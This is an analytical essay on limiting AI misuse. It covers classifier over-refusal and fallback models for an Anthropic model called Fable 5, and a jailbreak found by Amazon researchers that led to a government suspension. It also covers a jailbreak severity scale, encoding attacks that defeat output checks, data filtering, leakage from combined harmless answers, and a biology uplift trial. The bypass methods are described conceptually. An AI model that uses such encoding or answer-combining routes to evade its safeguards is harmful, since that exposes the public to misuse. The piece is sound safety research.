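| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
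| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, though it admits that defenders regularly carry out some of them, such as using techniques for avoiding detection. High-risk dual use includes much of what security professionals do every day. The client's permission makes that work legitimate, but a classifier can't verify that permission.

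Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, and as high-risk otherwise. This is a sensible way to think about uplift, but it must be hard to apply, since nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. More flaws also become low-risk whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls these requests its safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which amounts to choosing a low threshold *t*.

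The reported fallback rate of under 5% counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the Sonnet trial. If each request had an independent 0.25% chance of causing a fallback, about 5% of 20-request sessions would include at least one. Fable's classifiers also covered many more subjects.

Before the launch, Anthropic had outsiders try to break the safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them widely. It also keeps all traffic to the model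 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which is another drawback for businesses that don't want a supplier to store their data.

### What a fallback costs and what it leaves

If a classifier refuses a legitimate request, the user loses the whole benefit of the answer. With a fallback, they lose only the difference between the two models' answers:

> cost of a false alarm with refusal = *B*(strong model)
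>
> cost of a false alarm with fallback = *B*(strong model) − *B*(weak model)

If the weaker model's answer is three-quarters as useful as the stronger model's, users lose about as much from the 50,000 false alarms in the earlier example as they would from 12,500 refusals. They may lose almost nothing on an easy question, but fallback may be no better than refusal for a problem that only the stronger model can solve.

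*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, an independent test, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. This is only a rough comparison, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that users should compare occasionally being passed to Opus with getting Opus all the time, since Anthropic was never going to release the unrestricted model to everyone. This is a good defence of the launch for most people, but a much weaker one for a biologist whose questions nearly all went to Opus anyway.

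Falling back to Opus 4.8 gives a misuser more help than refusal does, because Opus may answer. But Opus 4.8 was already on sale to the public, so a misuser could have asked it directly. As long as that is true, refusing the request would mostly inconvenience honest users. The help a misuser still gets is then roughly what the weaker model is able and willing to give. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) accordingly reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

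How much the weaker model can still help a misuser depends on the task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This may be true of the hardest ones, but Opus also has weaker defences. In an internal Anthropic test reported by SC Media, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to help with offensive tasks in 5.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 56.6%. Most of these tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. Opus may therefore be enough for a misuser with modest aims.

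How much help users still get also changes when the developer changes the fallback model. By August 2026, the biology requests that Fable flagged were going to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable's biological ability, but Anthropic would have to reassess this for each replacement.

### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

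Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

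Anthropic had complied with the order but objected to it from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely.

Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so it isn't a neutral judge of how serious the finding was. Its comparison with other models is still the right kind of evidence, because if an attacker could find the same flaws with a model that was already available, the bypass gave them little or no uplift. The comparison doesn't show what else the bypass might have made possible, although Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the new model's unique abilities.

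The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extremely strong.

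Requests that the new classifier flagged went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had identified the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The change therefore made Fable more annoying for programmers but did little to hinder attackers using this technique. That may still have been a reasonable trade-off for ending the suspension.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

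The level depends on the sum of four ratings:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the method.

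If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the model reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates this with the software vulnerability Log4Shell. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, it would have given an attacker a new capability. The same jailbreak would add no capability today, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

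Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon found also offered little or no capability gain, so it would presumably rank at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic had just spent more than two weeks making that argument, so outsiders have some reason to be wary of a scale that supports it. But a measure of severity does need to account for what attackers can already do.

The baseline of tools an attacker already has includes other companies' models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable rates as less severe on this scale, even though attackers in general have become more dangerous.

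### Complaints and retuning

Users complained about the classifiers almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic said the safeguards were so strong that many users found them overly broad. But a classifier can flag a lot of honest debugging and still miss a well-disguised attack.

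Security professionals had particular reason to object because authorised test attacks and bug hunting are ordinary parts of their job, and Anthropic intended to block both. The company had also described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work and then trained a classifier to block it.

In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said it knew the false alarms were frustrating and was adjusting the biology and cyber classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. Users could report a mistaken flag or file an appeal. Anthropic also apologised for having made some safeguards invisible to users, which it had done because it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly, with fewer false alarms. Visible ones are easier to work around, and Anthropic expected that keeping them robust would cause more false alarms until the classifiers improved. Honest users need to know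 when a weaker model has answered them, but that notice also shows misusers which attempts failed.

The biology classifier changed most. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described how the company rewrote the constitution with expert advice, specified harmless uses in detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about their symptoms or lab results should now usually get an answer from Fable itself.

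Requests from researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Better training data can stop a classifier from mistaking a question about blood tests for one about bioweapons, but it can't enable the classifier to determine whether someone asking about a toxin intends to develop a drug or to harm someone.

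Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. The drop is therefore not a measure of classifier accuracy alone. The safety margin remains wide because the new model is more capable at cyber tasks, and Anthropic says its classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

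## Restricting a model to an approved set of replies

A classifier sometimes misjudges whether a text is harmful. A developer who wants certainty can instead approve a set of replies in advance and block everything else. Such a system can't do very much, but its developer can prove limits on its output that nobody can prove for a system that relies on a classifier.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe this kind of limit with a set and a function. The set *P* contains every text that the developer permits. The function *f* takes a reply *x* and determines what the user receives:

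> *f*(*x*) = *x*, if *x* is in *P*
>
> *f*(*x*) = *x*′, if it isn't, where *x*′ is some other text in *P*

The substitute *x*′ might be "I am unable to answer". Because the substitute also has to come from *P*, the user never receives a text from outside the set. (A fallback fits this definition only if the weaker model's answer has to pass the same check.)

The difficult part is defining *P*. A developer can define it by meaning, for example as all texts that give no instructions for a crime, or by form, for example as all texts that contain no word from a certain list. A simple program can check a text's form without error. Checking its meaning takes judgement, which developers usually leave to another language model.

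### Why nobody can guarantee a check on meaning

Language models write a lot of code, so a developer might want *P* to include only harmless programs. But Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program, from its text, whether it has that behaviour. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that if *P* depends on what programs do, no checker can always tell whether a given program belongs to it.

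For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete all your files if it finds one. The program is harmful only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is false. A checker would have to settle the conjecture before it could classify the program.

The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This would be wholly impractical, since even 1,000 bits of memory allow 2^1000 states. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but they point to antivirus software as evidence that the practical problem is still hard.

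Rice's theorem also allows a checker that makes only one kind of error. A cautious checker could reject every program that it can't prove harmless. It would have no under-refusals, but it would also reject a great many harmless programs.

The second result in the paper holds even for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow any instruction to rewrite its reply under a reversible rule, and that the recipient may know the rule when the checker doesn't. It also assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden after rewriting, as long as the recipient can turn it back. If Σⁿ stands for all texts of up to *n* tokens, then it follows that:

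> *P* = Σⁿ or *P* = ∅

The developer has to permit everything or nothing. Suppose *P* contained some texts and not others. For any text in *P*, there is a reversible rule that pairs it with a forbidden text, so the permitted text could be an encoding of the forbidden one. A checker that sees only the reply can't rule this out, so it would have to block every text in *P*.

Much of this result's force against classifiers comes from requiring them to be certain that a text is harmless. Any shopping list could be a coded message, so a classifier that had to rule this out would block them all. The result also depends on the model being able to follow arbitrary rewriting instructions and still give good answers. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo could do some rewriting but that its answers got worse. Today's models are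 presumably better at it.

The impossibility proof covers only checkers that examine the reply alone, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's exchange classifier, which also examines the prompt, or to the company's probe, which monitors the model's internal activity. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that such methods could offer guarantees either. But they acknowledge that their results describe worst cases, and that developers may accept evidence from testing instead of proof. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of attempted break-ins are evidence of this kind.

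### Choosing from a list

A developer who wants a guarantee can define *P* by form and keep it small. Glukhov and colleagues propose templates, which are replies that the developer writes beforehand, with blank fields for details such as names and dates. In their example, an imaginary email assistant has a template for reporting that a certain sender wants to meet on a certain date to discuss a certain topic. Banning certain words wouldn't provide a guarantee, because people can express the same meaning in other words.

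A laboratory-safety assistant for a university could work the same way. The developer collects past questions to the safety office and groups similar ones. Safety staff then write 200 replies that cover the common groups and check each one by hand. One reply tells the user to rinse acid off their skin under running water, take off any splashed clothing and go to the first-aid room in [building]. Another says the assistant can't help with this question and gives the safety office's phone number.

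When a student types that they have spilled acid on their hand, the model outputs only a number, such as 37. Ordinary software confirms that the number is between 1 and 200, fetches reply 37 and fills in the building from a list of twelve. If the model outputs anything else, the software sends the phone number instead, so the student never sees text written by the model.

Restricting a model to approved replies lets the developer guarantee that safety staff have checked every reply users receive. This holds even if somebody tricks the model completely, because the software cannot send any other reply.

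It is also possible to calculate how much the model's choice can tell the user. One bit is the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can convey, and a choice among 200 fixed replies conveys at most:

> log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits

A choice among the 200 approved replies can carry at most about 7.6 bits, while an ordinary reply of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to about 5,000. The lower figure applies only to a user who already has the list. Anyone else also learns the text of the reply, but the staff have checked that text, and the university should be happy to publish all 200.

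### What the list doesn't guarantee

A model can still choose the wrong reply from the approved set. Running water is good advice for most acid burns, but it makes a sodium fire worse, so a model that confuses the two accidents would give the student harmful advice.

The fields can also undermine the guarantee. A field with twelve buildings to choose from adds at most 3.6 bits. If the developer instead let the model write 100 characters there, using only letters and spaces, the field could carry about 475 bits, and nobody would have checked the text. In the 2023 proposal, a field could hold model-generated text. The 2024 version by Glukhov and colleagues is stricter: ordinary software fills each field from a set of permitted options.

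Combinations of replies take far longer to check than single replies. A list of 200 replies allows 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million sequences of three. If checking one reply takes ten minutes, the staff can check the whole list in about 33 hours, but checking every sequence of three, at ten minutes each, would take about 670 working years. Ignoring the order still leaves 1.3 million sets of three different replies. Glukhov and colleagues consider exhaustive checking of combinations infeasible.

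The risk that a user could combine approved replies into something harmful depends on the subject. It's hard to think of three pieces of first-aid advice that add up to something dangerous. But a user who knew how laboratory steps fit together might get more from 200 descriptions of techniques than the staff intended when they approved each one. That user would already need to know a good deal, though. In the extreme case, a system that could reply only with single letters could spell out any secret, but the user would have to know the secret already to ask for the right letters.

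The assistant also loses most of what makes a language model useful. It can no longer:

- advise on a substance or accident that the safety staff didn't foresee
- handle two problems at once, unless somebody wrote a reply for that combination
- ask a follow-up question that isn't on the list
- rephrase its advice for a student who didn't understand it
- work out how far to dilute a solution
- read through an experimental plan and point out the dangerous step.

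If the 200 replies cover 90% of the harmless questions, people who ask the other 10% get the phone number instead, which is an over-refusal rate of 10%.

The developer could also restrict the questions to a list. Glukhov and colleagues note that a table of questions and answers could then replace the model. This would be very secure, but it would add little for universities, which already have pages of frequently asked questions.

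Templates seem more promising when the output goes to another program. A calendar needs only a few commands, such as creating a meeting with certain people at a certain time. Glukhov and colleagues include templates in a larger design that gives every user, tool and file a security level. A tool normally accepts commands only from users at its own level or higher, but a template can let users at a lower level issue a few commands that the developer has already found harmless.

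A model restricted to approved replies doesn't help virologists or security researchers much. They want answers to questions nobody has written a reply for, and the replies they need most are ones a developer would hesitate to approve for all users.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Developers can also limit a model's replies by limiting its knowledge of a subject. The model can still produce any text, but its answers on that subject should be poor.

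Unlearning methods are meant to do this after the model is finished. In one method, circuit breaking, further training scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject. But Wybitul points out that many unlearning methods only mask the knowledge. In tests reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the effects of circuit breaking quickly wore off when the model received further training on text unrelated to biology, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

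Developers can instead leave the relevant text out of the training data, so that the model never learns the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They compiled a list of terms from papers on hazardous biology and searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed every such document, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

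The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The effect of filtering also lasted through more than ten times as much further training on the missing subject as the effects of earlier methods had. However, the questions tested factual knowledge that the researchers regard as a fairly harmless stand-in, and scores on them are weak evidence of whether someone could use the model to make a weapon.

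Removing whole documents from the training data can discard a lot of harmless text, because a long article may contain only one worrying paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in the rest of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did.

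The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, an unfiltered model matched the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, and matched the document-filtered model with about 1/30. The filtered models scored roughly at chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. The result is technically impressive, but it also shows the drawback of filtering, since nobody would want a doctor to rely on such a model.

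### Newer results on proteins

Developers already filter the training data of some specialised biology models released with open weights. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such filtering by comparing protein models of up to 3 billion parameters trained with and without viral proteins.

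In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. So the filter targeted the right subject, at least on average.

The effect varied widely between viral families. In the largest model, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by 0.018 for the influenza family. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline. The unfiltered models had also performed best on retroviruses in the tests of general protein prediction, so they had more ability to lose. Removing all viral proteins would therefore have hurt HIV researchers the most, while doing very little about influenza.

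Filtering was also cheap to reverse. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind and can't say how far the trend continues.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if someone already had suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data could become the main obstacle, and note that the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to produce. Protein sequences, however, are mostly public. Filtering probably protects best where the missing material is hard to find, which is also where a misuser would have gained the most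 from the model's help.

Filtering should last longer in models that users can reach only through a developer's interface, because those users usually can't retrain the model freely. But it matters more for open-weight models, which have few other safeguards.

### Why removal treats every user alike

A model that never learned virology lacks that knowledge whether the user is a terrorist or a vaccine designer with a biosafety certificate. The developer in effect makes one decision for every user and every future question, before seeing any of them.

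The decision to filter training data is also hard to revise. Anthropic was able to retrain Fable's biology classifier in the summer of 2026 after users complained, but a developer who discovers that a data filter removed too much has to conclude that the material is safe for everyone, put it back and train the model on it.

A developer could train several models and give each user the one that matches their authorisation. Wybitul considers this robust but impractical, since a developer might need dozens of versions. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same effect from a single model. They gave every layer of the network a small module for each sensitive subject. For example, the virology modules always learn from training text about virology, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. The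 developer then switches those modules off for users who aren't cleared for virology.

The test used an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Several modules could run together without harming performance, and one training run replaced five. The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, still far smaller than a leading model.

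An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that modules and filtering can both leave a model with much of the ability they are meant to remove. The researchers trained a tiny model on children's stories and left out certain topics. On stories about deadlines, one of the missing topics, the filtered model still did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. The model with modules did as well as one that had completed 61%. Stories about different topics use much of the same language, so a model can learn a lot about one kind from the others. Leaving out papers on computer attacks might also achieve little if the model learns most of the relevant skill from ordinary programming.

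O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to give knowledge back to some users. Their filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a weakness if anyone can supply the passage, although a person who already has it may not need the model. A developer who keeps the model behind an interface could use this ability by storing the sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. The researchers didn't build such a system, and it would work better for facts that can be looked up than for skills such as finding flaws in code.

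## Why a useful model still gives misusers some help

Refusals, classifiers and approved lists mostly judge one reply or one conversation at a time. A misuser who receives only permitted replies can still learn something from them. Residual assistance is the help that misusers still get from a model after the developer has applied its limits, and a short argument suggests that any useful model gives some:

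1. Harmful tasks draw on knowledge that harmless tasks also need.
2. A useful model supplies that knowledge.
3. Someone who gathers harmless answers can learn more from them together than from any one of them.

If all three are true, a model can help a misuser without ever giving a forbidden answer, and nobody has to trick it.

Dual-use requests exist because legitimate work and misuse require some of the same knowledge. For example, a student who grows human cells to test a cancer drug needs the same sterile technique as someone who grows them to make a virus. Some knowledge has almost no peaceful use, and a developer can withhold it without making the model much less useful. But a model that provides the shared knowledge still gives misusers some help.

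A developer can avoid supplying the shared knowledge by making the model less useful, as with the laboratory-safety assistant and its 200 approved replies.

A misuser can combine harmless answers into a harmful whole. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues therefore conclude that no limit on single replies can guarantee safety without severely restricting the model's usefulness. Combining answers helps a misuser with some expertise more than a novice, who may not know how the parts fit together.

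*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) states this informal argument mathematically. It distinguishes between getting a model to produce a particular forbidden text, which either happens or doesn't, and learning something from it, which can happen gradually. Jailbreak tests measure only whether the model produces forbidden text, so a model could score 100% on them and still teach a misuser a good deal.

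Glukhov and colleagues compare this to an old problem with private data. A combination of ordinary details, such as a birth date and a postcode, can be enough to identify someone in a dataset, though organisations used to assume that removing names prevented this. Privacy researchers responded by measuring how much each release of data reveals, and Glukhov and colleagues do the same for a model's replies.

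### Measuring what the replies reveal

Take a harmful question *q* with a correct answer *a*\*, which the developer wants to keep from misusers. Let *p*_before be a misuser's confidence in *a*\* before using the model, and *p*_after their confidence once they have read its replies. Then the information leakage is:

> leakage = *p*_after × ln(*p*_after ÷ *p*_before)

If the replies raise the misuser's confidence from 0.10 to 0.40, the leakage is 0.4 × ln 4, or about 0.55, where ln is the natural logarithm.

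| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the logarithm by the final confidence makes the leakage a hundred times greater for a rise from 0.10 to 0.90 than for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. The logarithm alone would be the same for both, since both are ninefold, but someone who is 90% sure of an answer might act on it, while someone who is 0.9% sure still has no idea. The last row shows that an expert may gain little from the same replies because they were nearly certain already.

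Replies count as help only if they make a misuser more confident in the correct harmful answer, so the developer has no reason to mind if they leave the misuser certain of a wrong one. In the paper's experiment, one model got better at answering restricted biology and chemistry questions by drawing on a larger, filtered model's replies to related questions.

### From one reply to many

Language models generate text partly at random, so replies to the same question can range from revealing to useless. Glukhov and colleagues therefore average the leakage over all the replies a model might give. If half of its replies each leak 0.55 and the rest leak nothing, the expected leakage is about 0.28.

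The developer then chooses a limit, ε (epsilon), and requires that

> expected leakage ≤ ε

for every question a misuser might ask and every starting belief the developer thinks a misuser might have. This is a demanding requirement. A system that leaks nothing to most people but a lot to someone with one unusual piece of background knowledge fails it.

A limit on one reply doesn't settle how much someone can learn from twenty. The researchers prove that if every reply meets the limit, the expected leakage from *k* questions satisfies:

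> total leakage ≤ *k* × ε + *D*

*D* measures how much the replies depend on one another once the harmful answer is fixed. It is zero if the replies are independent given that answer, or if the answer fully determines each reply. In those cases, twenty questions can leak at most twenty times as much as one.

The total can be much higher when *D* isn't zero. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code. One reply is a random four-digit number, and another is the number you add to it to get the code, ignoring any fifth digit in the sum. Either number alone gives no information about the code, so each reply has zero leakage and *k* × ε can be zero. Anyone with both numbers can work out the code, so *D* has to account for all of that leakage. A checker that looked at each reply separately would correctly find no leakage in either.

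Real replies aren't built like this, but the example shows why a developer can't work out the total from single replies without knowing how they relate. The theorem also assumes that the system handles each question without memory of earlier ones, since a user can always start a new conversation.

### What the limit costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues describe one simple mechanism that meets the limit. Researchers who ask people about embarrassing behaviour sometimes use randomised response, in which chance partly determines what each person says, so that no single answer gives anyone away. For a language model, the mechanism returns the real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. If *L* is the worst-case expected leakage of the unrestricted model on one question, then:

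> *t* = ε ÷ *L* (or 1, if ε is larger than *L*)

With *L* = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the model may give its real reply 10% of the time.

Someone who gets a blank can ask again. With a 10% chance each time, they would have an 88% chance of at least one real reply in 20 attempts. A developer who wants the limit of 0.05 to cover all 20 questions therefore has to divide it among them, which leaves 0.0025 for each. If *D* is zero, the results are:

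| Questions the limit has to cover | Limit for each question | Share of real replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

If blank answers are worth nothing to legitimate users, replacing real answers with blanks reduces the model's value to them by the same proportion as it reduces what misusers learn. To limit what a misuser learns from 20 questions, the model would give a legitimate user a real answer only one time in 200.

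Nobody would pay for a model that answers one question in 200, and the researchers offer the mechanism as an illustration. A developer could apply it only to sensitive subjects and let the model answer requests for poems normally. But the virologist would still get one answer in 200, and the developer would have to know which subjects were sensitive, which is hard when the worry is that someone could combine ordinary answers.

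A random blank is also a crude way to limit leakage. A partial answer of the kind that safe-completion produces might tell an honest user a lot and a misuser little. The researchers therefore prove a more general result, which applies to any mechanism that keeps expected leakage from a reply below ε. If *G* is the information that a legitimate learner can expect to gain from the reply, then:

> *G* ≤ ε + *H* + *R*

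*H* is how uncertain someone with the misuser's beliefs about the harmful question would remain about the learner's answer. *R* is what the reply teaches the misuser about harmless answers to the harmful question. For example, a reply might convince someone that the best way to do a job is harmless, which is information but not leakage. The bound has to hold for every harmful question and every misuser the developer worries about, so the pair with the smallest *H* + *R* determines it.

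Say a student's question has eight equally likely answers. There are ln 8, or about 2.08, units of information to learn. To keep the example simple, assume that the misuser already knows the answer to the harmful question, that *R* is zero, and that ε is 0.05:

| How the harmful question relates to the student's | *H* | Most the student can gain | Share of what there is to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
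| It has the same answer | 0 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Its answer narrows the student's eight options to two | 0.69 | 0.74 | 36% |
| It has nothing to do with the student's | 2.08 | 2.08 | 100% |

The bound is tight when the harmless and the harmful question have the same answer. This is roughly true of the vaccine designer's question about antibodies, so under a strict limit on leakage, neither the designer nor someone trying to evade the immune system can learn much. It loosens when the questions have little in common, and it doesn't restrict answers to a question about Roman history at all.

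So the trade-off is unavoidable only where legitimate and harmful uses overlap, though that includes most of the work that dual-use limits affect. This is narrower than the paper's statement that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". A loose bound means only that this theorem doesn't rule out good answers for honest users, not that they are guaranteed to get them.

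Developers also can't use the theorems to work out how much help a real model gives. To calculate *L*, they would need a list of harmful questions, a description of what misusers believe, and the leakage from every question misusers could ask. Nobody has these, and there are too many combinations of questions to check. In practice, researchers have to test models with people.

### Information is not yet harm

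Leakage measures what someone believes, and uplift measures what they can do. The two can be far apart. Suppose a biological project needs the right information, enough skill at the bench, and suitable materials, and that a novice has independent chances of 10%, 5% and 20% of having each. Their chance of success is:

> 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1%

If a model raises the chance of having the right information to 40%, the chance of success rises by 0.3 percentage points, to 0.4%. That is a small increase from a considerable amount of leakage, but it could still matter if success meant a pandemic. A model might also improve the other two chances, by coaching someone through the lab work or helping them find a supplier.

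Biologists have long argued about how much of an obstacle the need for practical skill is. Michael Imperiale, a virologist quoted in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that making a virus isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells. People in the field call this practical skill tacit knowledge, and they learn it by doing an experiment, getting it wrong and working out why.

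By early 2025, models seemed good at troubleshooting experiments, judging by written tests. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a written test can't show whether a beginner with o3 could do the experiment.

### A trial in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models, which were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

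The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus was one used in gene therapy. Staff gave them safety training, a short course on using language models, and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

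The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded that a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

The low success rates also make it hard to rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. A developer would therefore overstate the main result by citing it as proof that models don't help.

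Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the model group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the estimate as rough.

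Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to think less of them, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that they would have helped.

The trial measured how much these models helped without safety classifiers, so it doesn't directly measure residual assistance. The models' refusal training presumably still had an effect. Adding classifiers should have reduced the help, if it changed it at all. The laboratory was also fully equipped, whereas a real misuser would have to set one up and obtain the materials.

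Other features of the trial could make it understate the danger. The participants were mostly undergraduates with fixed working hours, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the model. A determined misuser might get more out of the same tools. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't serve as a worst-case estimate.

The models were also much weaker than current ones. The trial began with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before it ended.

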